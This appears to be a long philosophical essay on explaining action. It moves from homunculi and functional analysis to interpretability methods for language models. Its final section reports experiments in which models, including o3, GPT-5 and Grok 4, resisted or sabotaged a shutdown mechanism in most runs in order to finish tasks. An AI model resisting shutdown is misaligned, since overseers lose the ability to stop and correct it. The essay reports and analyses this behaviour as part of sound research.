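In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) met this objection with a theory on which people tie their shoes because a little man in the head follows instructions for tying shoes. He argued that the instructions explain the behaviour, while the little man only stands in for faculties that nobody can yet specify. Mentioning him makes that ignorance explicit. Stich and Nichols consider the paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that a person uses unconsciously.

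Dennett's teams of sub-agents, or homunculi, are meant to stop this regress, since each homunculus is less clever than the one it helps to explain. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) repeats an example from 1978 in which a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. The first homunculi are "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like", and the last only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers.

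The analysis must explain how the simpler parts work together, because coordinating them may itself take intelligence. If one part selects when to use each of the others, that part must be broken down too. Until this is done, the analysis has not fully explained the capacity. In the tea example, physiologists can say a good deal about the bottom rows of the table, but picking out the cup because she would like some tea still involves much of what we wanted to explain.

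### Where the analysis can stop

In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins gave a general account of how such an analysis ends. He distinguished two ways to explain why something has a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. One is to show that it follows from a general law. For example, some objects rise when released under water because they weigh less than the water they displace, and by Archimedes' principle the water pushes them up with a force equal to the weight of that water. The law applies to everything in water, including things that sink.

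The other way to explain a disposition is to analyse it into simpler ones. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker or machine on it can perform one task, and performing those tasks in the right order produces a car. This explanation uses no law of nature about assembly lines. Cummins thought that the two kinds of explanation connect if general laws can explain the simplest dispositions in the analysis. For an action such as reaching for something, a motor neuron's firing is a good place to stop the analysis, because the laws of chemistry and electricity that explain it also hold outside intentional action.

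For Cummins, a part's function is whatever it does that helps to explain the capacity being analysed. This does not depend on a designer's intentions or on evolution. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, we would still say that their wings have the function of enabling them to fly. An analysis that ends with the functions of simple parts therefore does not reintroduce purposes. A drawback is that, by his definition, a thing must be able to perform its function. A hand too badly injured to grip would not have the function of gripping, so it is hard to say what has gone wrong with it.

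Marr's three levels are three questions that a researcher can ask about any one homunculus, rather than three ranks of homunculi. Marr illustrated them with a cash register. At the computational level, the researcher asks what the machine works out and why. It adds prices, and addition is suitable because, among other things, the order in which a customer puts the goods on the counter should not change the bill. At the level of representation and algorithm, she asks how the machine represents numbers and by what steps it adds them, for example digit by digit from the right. At the level of implementation, she asks what carries out the steps, which could be gears or transistors.

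We can ask the same questions about the subsystem that predicts where the woman's hand is:

- *Computational level.* It works out the hand's present position, because the latest information is out of date.
- *Representation and algorithm.* It might multiply speed by delay, as in the example above, or draw on a record of how earlier reaches went.
- *Implementation.* Some group of neurons carries out the steps.

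The levels are less independent than they look. Prediction is necessary because nerves transmit signals with a delay, so a researcher who knew nothing about implementation might not realise that prediction was needed.

### The join between intention and movement

Between the woman's intention to drink some tea and the commands to her muscles, there must be a point where one kind of state hands over to another. The states that plan and monitor movements are motor representations. Butterfill, in *Twin Interface Problems*, starts from four claims about how they relate to intentions:

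1. Motor representations specify goals.
2. Intentions specify goals.
3. Some actions involve both.
4. People do not combine the two in reasoning.

The interface problem is to explain why the goals nevertheless match, and not by accident. Two goals match if achieving one would normally achieve at least part of the other or help to cause it. For example, when the woman intends to drink from her own cup, her motor system prepares to grasp that cup and not her neighbour's.

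To test the first claim, that motor representations can be about the results of movements and not only about muscles and joints, researchers have kept the result the same while changing the movement, and the other way round. With normal pliers, one grasps an object by closing the hand, and with reverse pliers by opening it. Some neural activity in the motor system accompanies the grasping whichever way the hand moves. Other experiments compared similar grasps that led to eating an object or to putting it somewhere, and the activity differed with the result.

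Butterfill and Sinigaglia support the last claim by arguing that intentions and motor representations have different formats. A line on a map and a list of directions can represent the same route, but the route is easier to reverse with the map. A difference in how easy a task is can therefore be evidence of a difference in format. People make more mistakes judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand when the hand's position would be awkward to adopt. This does not happen with comparable judgements about rotated letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, do equally well with hands and letters. This suggests that motor and visual representations differ in format. As for intentions, one can think about reaching for a cup on the far side of a hall, but it is hard to imagine doing it in the way that feels like acting, because one's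 arm is too short.

The inference from performance to format is inconclusive. In the lecture handout, Butterfill gives format as the reason for the fourth claim, but puts a question mark after "format". The problem remains even if the reason is something else.

The woman may have decided during the previous speech to have some tea, and she sees many cups without reaching for them. Both points count against the suggestion that the sight of the cup causes both the intention and the motor representation. Another possibility is that something translates the intention into motor terms, but Butterfill and Sinigaglia object that nobody knows how such a translation would work or even how to study it. This is a serious gap for functional decomposition, because a translator that understood both formats would be a homunculus whose own intelligence needed explaining.

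Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own solution avoids translation. Someone who says "Follow this route!" can point to a map instead of describing the route in words. Similarly, someone can imagine a movement, such as grasping a mug, and think "I'll do *that*". Her thought refers to the action by relying on the motor representation involved in imagining it. She need not imagine grasping every time she wants tea. She needs experience of grasping to acquire the concept, but can then reuse it, much as someone can remember a route without the map. They add that seeing a mug can involve representing its shape and the orientation of its handle in motor terms, so her intention can refer to that particular mug in the same way.

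This is a plausible account of what the intention is about, but it explains less about how the intention gets the hand moving. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie (2017) proposed that intentions connect to movements through motor schemas, which are stored patterns for actions such as grasping. A person builds up these schemas with practice, and details like the width of the grip are filled in at the time of the action. It may help to distinguish an intention that sets an end from a more practical one that settles the means. If Burnston is right that possible actions compete and that verbal thoughts only influence the competition, intentions are connected to movements more loosely than any of these accounts suggest. An intention could then make one grasp more likely to win without specifying it.

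### Can part of a brain decide?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that homunculi are a mistake even when they are stupid. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Words such as "decide" and "believe" get their meaning from what whole people and animals do.
2. No part of a brain does anything that would count as deciding or believing.
3. So it makes no sense to say that part of a brain decides or believes something.

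They call this error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Their objection is that nobody has said what would count as finding a decision in the motor cortex, not that neuroscientists have looked for one there and failed.

In *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism. Two dilemmas for the intentional stance*, Balderas Rosas (2014) describes how Dennett applies the intentional stance to the brain and attributes simpler and simpler psychological properties to its parts. Dennett can add that people often extend words beyond their usual meaning. For example, few people object when an engineer says that a calculator remembers a number, and they don't expect it to recall past experiences.

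Bennett and Hacker also accept that a leg can hurt and a head can itch, so they can't rely on a general ban on applying psychological words to parts of animals. They need to show that "predict" and "compare" are more like "decide" than like "itch".

The best way to settle the matter is to restate the explanation without the psychological word. "This subsystem predicts where the hand is" can become "its activity varies with the hand's current position before signals from the hand arrive, and corrections to the movement depend on that activity". This loses nothing important, so here the objection is only about wording. But if someone says the woman reached for the tea because her motor cortex decided to, and can't put this in other terms, Bennett and Hacker are right, because he has explained one decision by another and made it harder to say whose decision it was.

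### Does the person drop out?

In 1969 Dennett distinguished the personal level of explanation, which concerns people, their sensations and their activities, from the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system. He later gave up the idea that the personal level is independent. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends the original distinction. She thinks that actions belong to persons, and that only the personal level lets us see a person's reasons making a difference to what happens. A description of only the parts, such as fingers opening and muscles pulling, leaves out the person having a cup of tea.

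Hornsby accepts research on the parts but objects, with some justification, to treating it as a deeper version of the explanation by reasons. According to *Uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, everyday explanations are "horizontal" because they cite mental events that came before the behaviour, while explanations that cite a person's components are "vertical". Vertical explanations suit questions about a capacity, but they may not show why the woman reached for the tea and not the water.

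A supporter of decomposition can reply that the person disappears only if we describe the parts one at a time. Nobody could tell from a list of an engine's parts that it drives a car, but they could if they also knew how the parts are arranged and what they do. Likewise, the full analysis of the reach starts with a woman who wants tea, and it should imply that her hand would have gone elsewhere if the cup had been empty. Hornsby could answer that this still doesn't explain why tea was worth reaching for. An analysis of how the woman reaches can't explain that, although an analysis of how people come to value things might explain why tea seemed worth reaching for to her.

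### Is a functional analysis only a sketch?

Fodor and Cummins thought that a functional analysis is a different kind of explanation from a description of a mechanism. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue instead, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of its structure missing. Once researchers fill in that structure, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a summary of the argument, Piccinini concludes that psychology is not independent of neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

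Their view fits how researchers would treat the table about the tea. If physiologists showed that nothing in the nervous system predicts where the hand is, psychologists would have to cross out part of the third row. Fodor had already accepted that much. The remaining disagreement is about whether an analysis is unsatisfactory just because it leaves out structure.

Barberis's *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs* treats both functional analysis and mechanistic explanation as explanation by idealised models, and argues that models involve trade-offs, including one between generality and precision. A robot arm might also predict, compare and correct. The analysis in the table's third row would then be true of both the robot and the woman, but if we added details about her neurons, it would no longer apply to the robot. For someone who wants to know what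 the two have in common, those details would make the explanation worse.

*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* raises a further objection, that Piccinini and Craver support their main premise by appealing to what functional analyses *should* be. Even if psychologists ought to aim at complete mechanisms, it doesn't follow that they now offer sketches of mechanisms. Barrett also defends the older view in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*.

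Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, grants that leaving out structural details is not enough to make functional analysis distinct from mechanistic explanation. She thinks functional analysis depends on how a task is structured, and that the two kinds of explanation are distinct if the task's structure does not depend on the mechanism. Reaching before grasping is a promising case, because anything that picks up a cup from a distance has to get to it first, whatever its body is made of. Predicting the hand's position is less promising, because a creature with much faster nerves might not need to predict it.

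### Parts without a single job

Dennett came to doubt that brains divide as neatly as a programmer's flow chart. In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) still defended his homunculi but took up Douglas Hofstadter's criticism that systems designed entirely from the top down use their machinery too efficiently. A designer who knows all the tasks in advance can create one component for each and leave none idle. Dennett thought that learning, like evolution, lacks such foresight and so tends to produce parts with several functions.

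In 2008 Dennett regretted calling the homunculi a committee, because the word suggests an orderly bureaucracy. He now thought that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that those with more influence in their networks do better. He wrote that he had stopped dividing homunculi into simpler ones a step too early, since a neuron is itself a small agent with needs. This does not restart the regress, because a neuron's needs are no more mysterious than a yeast cell's. But it does make each box in a psychologist's chart less likely to correspond to one piece of brain.

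Dennett's clearest example was an artificial neural network that has learned to tell dogs from cats. One of its units may be active whenever the subject is dogs. If we disable that unit, which we might have called the network's symbol for a dog, the network still recognises dogs almost as well as before. But the network stops working if we keep that unit and disable the ones whose activity seemed to be noise.

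Cummins's definition allows for such cases, because the simpler capacities in an analysis may belong to the whole system rather than to its components. The analysis "it recognises dogs by their ears and muzzles" could therefore be correct for a network in which no unit detects ears. However, a researcher who disables one unit at a time may never find out whether the analysis is right.

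## Explaining neural networks by circuits or by representations

If no unit in an artificial neural network stands for dogs, a researcher needs another way to explain how the network recognises them. One option is to look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Another is to look for an internal representation, a state that carries information about something and that the network uses as information about that thing.

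Neural networks are a good test of the claim that a complete record of low-level events would explain behaviour. A neuroscientist can record from only a few of the cells in a brain and can't repeat the same moment. Someone studying a network can read every number in it, repeat an input exactly, and change one number to see what else changes. Jonas and Kording had this kind of access to a microprocessor and still learned little about how it worked. Engineers already understood the chip, but nobody designed the mechanisms inside a trained network, so researchers have no design to consult.

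### Weights, activations and features

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial neural network as a set of simple units joined by directed links. Each link has a weight, a number for its strength. Each unit has an activation, which depends on the weighted sum of the activations of the units that feed into it. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network gives suitable outputs. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

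*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) explains that many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. This may happen because networks represent more concepts than they have units. Researchers therefore look for features, interpretable properties encoded as directions in the network's activations. A direction is a combination of activations across many units, such as "the third unit up by two and the seventh down by one".

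### Two meanings of "top-down"

Researchers use "top-down" in two senses when they study neural networks, and the first concerns what they study. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) call the study of neurons and circuits bottom-up, and the study of activity patterns across large populations of units top-down. Their example of a top-down method is representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It involves finding the direction that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then using that direction to monitor or control a model. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) draw much the same contrast in *UniCog*.

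The other use concerns where a researcher begins. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), a researcher using a top-down method starts with a hypothesised algorithm and tries to match it to the network. One using a bottom-up method first isolates a circuit and then works out what its parts do.

These uses correspond to the two senses that matter for explaining action, the vocabulary of the explanans and the order of inquiry. They cut across each other:

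| | Begins with a hypothesis | Begins with the network's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Studies representations across many units | Looking for two supposed ingredients of jealousy | Finding which concepts a model is ready to put into words |
| Studies components and their connections | Testing whether a particular unit stores a sum | Tracing how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" |

The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" can be confusing because researchers apply them differently. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe all of it as top-down, while Shou and Guan use it as their example of a bottom-up approach.

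### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas.

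The researchers used a method set out by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It has four steps:

1. *Train a substitute.* A second network learns to reproduce the outputs of some of the model's layers. Its training penalises it for having many units active at once, and the few that are active often correspond to recognisable concepts. These units serve as the features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.
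2. *Correct the substitute for one prompt.* The researchers add whatever the substitute gets wrong as "error" terms. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. On that prompt, the corrected substitute matches the original exactly.
3. *Draw a graph.* Each arrow from one feature to another has a size, which is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
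4. *Simplify the graph.* The researchers remove the features and arrows that contribute little, and group related features under labels such as "Texas". They choose a label by looking at the texts on which a feature is active.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.4 (these numbers are invented). It contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the input of "say Austin". If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 0.7, the total input is 1.5, and the graph shows how much each feature contributed.

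In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features. The "Texas" features combined with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used the intermediate step and a shortcut at the same time.

Since the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and his colleagues had to check that the original model worked in the same way. They did so by changing groups of features in the original:

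| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most informative. The researchers had found the "California" features by running a similar prompt about Oakland. If the model had relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital.

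Lindsey and colleagues call their approach bottom-up, and they do explain the model's answer by its internal states, but they identify one of those states by what it represents, Texas. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, here a pattern of activation, from its *content*, here Texas. An explanation that cited only vehicles would be the closest equivalent to Hull's colourless movements. It would be a very long list of numbers that predicted "Austin", but it wouldn't show that replacing one group of those numbers changes which US state is represented.

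### Writing towards a rhyme

In another case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to improvise until it reached the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. The model usually changed the earlier words so that the ending made sense. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

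The words leading up to the rhyme therefore depended on the ending, much as a rat's movements through a maze depend on where the food is. The evidence is limited because the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they couldn't tell whether the model had no plan or their method had missed it.

### What the graphs leave out

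Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Some of the gaps come from the substitute. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well it could replace the relevant layers of a smaller model without being corrected for each prompt. The largest version of the substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original model in half of the cases. They chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the score.

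Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there. Simplifying the graph by removing nine tenths of its features typically loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounted for.

The experiments on the original model are also only a partly independent test of the graph. When the researchers change a feature, they hold certain earlier activations at chosen values, which guarantees that some of the effects will agree with the graph. So they put most weight on changes in the model's answers, such as the switch to "Sacramento", which the method does not guarantee.

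### Probing and steering

Researchers can study representations without tracing the connections between them. *Probing* means reading a variable from a network's activations. *Steering* means pushing the activations in a chosen direction and watching how its behaviour changes. Probing can show that a state carries information, and steering can help show that the network uses it.

Shou and Guan applied both methods to jealousy of someone who does better than you. They took two ingredients from psychology, the other person's superiority and the importance of the activity to a person's sense of self. For each ingredient, they collected 200 pairs of short stories, with the two stories in a pair differing in that ingredient. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next singer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words.

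The direction for a concept is the average difference between the activations in the two halves of each pair. For example, suppose a network has only two units and there are two pairs of stories:

1. In the first pair, the activations are (3, 1) when the rival succeeds and (1, 1) when he fails. The difference is (2, 0).
2. In the second pair, they are (4, 3) and (2, 1). The difference is (2, 2).
3. The average difference, (2, 1), is the direction for superiority.
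4. To probe a new state such as (3, 2), we multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. A state of (1, 2) scores only 4, so the first story is more likely to contain a superior rival.
5. To steer the second state towards superiority, we can add the direction to it, which gives (3, 3).

Shou and Guan tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the middle and later layers, the probe gave the higher score to the right story in almost every pair. Adding either direction made the models rate situations as more jealousy-provoking, and subtracting it lowered the ratings. A direction for the day of the week, used as a placebo, had little effect. The placebo matters because a large change in any direction might disturb a model enough to change its answers.

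These results need careful interpretation. The researchers kept only pairs that a model had already judged correctly, which helps explain the probes' near-perfect accuracy. They also adjusted the strength of the push until it worked, using 15 for the Llama and Qwen models and 3,000 for the Gemma models, whose activations are much larger. Because the models were rating described situations, the experiment is evidence about how they represent jealousy and doesn't establish whether they are ever jealous.

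### Information that is present, and information that is used

A successful probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this to a finding about human vision. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. Likewise, language models encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on.

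Steering deals with this problem, but Hu and colleagues point out that showing that a state makes a difference doesn't show what it contributes. If researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings badly, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a time and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that the bird needs for singing, so it makes the silenced region look more important than it is. Disabling a component of a neural network can make it look less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate.

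Shou and Guan's superiority direction probably affects the models' ratings. But it might represent the rival's success, the unfairness of the situation, or something else that occurs with both. To find out, a researcher could write some stories in which the rival succeeds fairly and others in which he cheats, and see whether the direction tracks success or unfairness.

It also matters which network's activations a researcher reads. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of cognitive abilities in six language models, including GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. They trained a separate network to infer hidden variables from the text that each model wrote. When a model got a mathematical problem wrong, these variables were 1.1 to 2 times as active, and using them to choose between candidate answers improved accuracy by up to 7.5 per cent. This is useful, but the variables belong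 to the network that reads the text, so for GPT-4o at least, the study is closer to a careful analysis of behaviour than to an examination of the model's activations.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, identifies representations by their effects instead of by matched stories. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how each activation pattern affects what a model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If strengthening a pattern tends to make the word "France" more likely later on, the researchers treat the model as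 ready to say "France", even if the word never appears.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the set of representations it identifies to a *global workspace*. According to the neuroscientific theory of that name, a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while the rest stays automatic. The paper's example of available content is a plan about where to go shopping, and its example of automatic processing is the circuits that adjust your posture as you read.

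The flexible use matters most for explaining behaviour. Once the representation of France is active, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. The researchers also report that a model prevented from using these representations still produced fluent language and recalled simple facts, but lost what they call higher-order cognitive functions. If so, the single description "it has France in mind" could account for a range of answers that would otherwise need separate explanations.

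In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory, place the representations in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Their commentary is not a fully independent check, because they exchanged drafts and questions with Lindsey while the Anthropic team was still revising its report.

The lens has an advantage over ordinary probing because it picks out patterns that affect the output. But because it averages over contexts, it can hide a pattern that makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. And because it looks for words the model is ready to output, it may miss states that influence the model's behaviour without ever corresponding closely to any words.

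### Swapping a stored sum

Researchers who already have an algorithm in mind can test it more strictly, using a framework called *causal abstraction*. Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs their total. Someone thinks that it first adds the first two numbers, stores the result, and then adds the third. The test runs as follows:

1. Give the network 1, 2 and 3, and record its output, which is 6. If the hypothesis is right, it stored 1 + 2 = 3 along the way.
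2. Give it 4, 5 and 6, and copy the state that supposedly stores 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but insert the copied state in place of the original one.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, since none of the inputs add up to 12 without the swap. But this particular test can't tell which two numbers the network added first. If the state stored the sum of the last two, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. A second run with more widely spaced numbers separates the possibilities:

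| What the copied state stores | Output when it comes from 4, 5, 6 | Output when it comes from 10, 20, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | 9 | 15 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 33 |
| The sum of the first and third | 12 | 52 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 61 |
| The total | 15 | 70 |

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition. An algorithm abstracts a network if we can map the network's states onto the algorithm's states so that every state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network, and changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. In practice, researchers carry out many swaps and report how often the output is what the algorithm predicts.

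The stored sum can be spread across more than one unit. Let *S* be the sum of the first two numbers and *c* the third. Suppose one unit has an activation of *S* + 2*c* and another has an activation of 2*S* + *c*, and later layers add the two and divide by 3. For 1, 2 and 3, *S* and *c* are both 3, so the activations are (9, 9) and the output is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, *S* is 9 and *c* is 6, so the activations are (21, 24) and the output is 15.

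Copying only the first unit from the second run to the first gives (21, 9) and an output of 10. Copying only the second unit gives (9, 24) and an output of 11. Someone who tested one unit at a time would therefore reject a correct hypothesis. To avoid this, they can translate the activations into *S* and *c*, replace only *S*, and translate back. With *S* at 9 and *c* at 3, the activations become (15, 21), and the output is (15 + 21) ÷ 3 = 12.

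### When every algorithm fits

The method can also go wrong in the translation. In the example, the translation is linear, meaning it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds them, but the definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated translations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if there are no limits on the translation, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

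Two assumptions are that different inputs leave the network in different internal states and that every output can come from some internal state. Roughly, the translation can then do the addition that the hypothesis attributes to the network. It can recover 1, 2 and 3 from the state they produce, add whichever two the hypothesis specifies, and label the state with the sum. After the swap, it can find an internal state that makes the network output 12. The test succeeds even if the network never added the first two numbers as a separate step.

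Sutter and his colleagues then showed that this happens in practice, using a task in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". With a flexible enough translation, the hypothesised algorithm predicted the result of every swap in language models whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so they can't be using the algorithm. On a different task, earlier work had found that the hypothesised algorithm was easier to match to a network's first layer than to later ones. With flexible translations, that difference disappeared.

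Researchers usually restrict the translations to linear ones. This blocks the proof, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information in non-linear ways, which a linear translation could miss. Sutter and his colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled way to weigh a translation's complexity against better predictions.

One of their results suggests a partial solution. As training went on, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. So a researcher could report how complicated a translation she needed for the trained network and for an untrained one. If both translations are equally complicated, the match is no evidence of what the network learned.

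Even with restrictions, a network may not have a single correct explanation. Sun and Toneva cite a proof by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, so the problem arises whether a researcher starts from the circuit or the algorithm. Sun and Toneva suggest asking the more modest question of whether two networks work in the same way, without first specifying how either one works.

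Their test creates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variants of one should resemble the other network as much as they resemble each other. They tried it on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43, while a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01.

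These networks are a clear case of multiple realisation. All 600 behaved almost identically, yet they fell into distinct groups at a level between behaviour and individual weights. The test still faces the dilemma, because it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.

### Is circuit-level work worth the effort?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of research on mechanistic interpretability have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed basic assumption. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers in May 2025, amid disagreement in the field. In March, researchers at Google DeepMind had announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe activations as a small number of active features.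 In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for more work on interpretability, partly because the law requires some decisions to be explainable and because AI systems predict the structure of proteins without giving biologists much insight into them.

Anthropic's results offer some support to the critics. Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, and they doubt that a graph could describe a model faithfully without being overwhelmingly large. A graph that large may not count as an explanation if an explanation has to be simpler than what it explains.

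Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is reductionist. In biology, a mechanism can have parts that are themselves mechanisms, as a nerve cell does, and no level is more real than the others. Researchers can look for mechanisms made of whole representations as well as of single units. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one feature or several more specific ones. This may only mean that different sets of parts suit different purposes, though people often treat it as a failure.

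This is a good defence of looking for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the smallest ones are worth the effort. The evidence Hu and colleagues collect tends to favour higher levels. Circuit-level algorithms have stayed fairly stable during training and across model sizes, even when the components that carry them out have changed. When researchers train several sparse autoencoders independently, the individual features vary, but the broader regions of activation they cover are reproducible.

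A better argument for starting from components is that this can reveal mechanisms we didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method. A researcher who began with a hypothesis would probably have tested that method and found no match.

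The same feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so its volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the model gave the year as 1998. It is hard to see how anyone could have guessed this connection. But the researchers admit that they did not write down their expectations beforehand. They also see top-down methods as complementing their own.

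In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers start from a practical problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and use the simplest method that works, whether or not it uncovers the underlying mechanism. By this standard, a direction that reliably lowers a model's jealousy ratings would be useful even if nobody knew exactly what it represents.

But in that case nobody could say when the direction would stop working. If it represents a rival's success, it should also work on stories about business or sport. If it represents something peculiar to the wording of Shou and Guan's stories, it may fail on stories written by other people. More testing can reveal such a failure, but only for the kinds of story the testers think to include. Circuit tracing is not yet a reliable alternative. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found nothing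 wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance they would have missed the problem.

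## Beliefs and goals as explanations of what AI systems do

Someone may explain why a language model disabled a script meant to switch it off by saying that the model wanted to stay on. This explanation leaves out circuits and activations. But if the disabled script is the only evidence that the model wanted this, the explanation is circular, like explaining a woman's vote by a wish we infer only from her vote.

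### What a goal has to explain

A goal explains a system's behaviour only if it also predicts behaviour beyond what suggested it. Suppose a model books train journeys for a company and has always picked the cheapest. If its goal is to save the company money, it should take a more expensive train when the cheapest would require a hotel stay that costs more than the fare saved, whereas a model that only picks the lowest number in the price column would still book the cheapest train.

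The behaviour should also change in the right way when someone changes the supposed goal or belief. If the manager says that speed now matters more than cost, the model should switch to faster trains. If it learns that the listed fares leave out a booking fee, it should add the fee before comparing them. Experimenters relied on the same reasoning when they spoiled the food a rat had worked for.

Finally, the goal has to explain the behavior better than simpler explanations do. One is that the instruction was ambiguous and the model did what it took the user to be asking for. Another is that the model was continuing a familiar kind of text, since people have written many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off.

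### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a fuller version of the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to fetch its next problem. Partway through, they told each model that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

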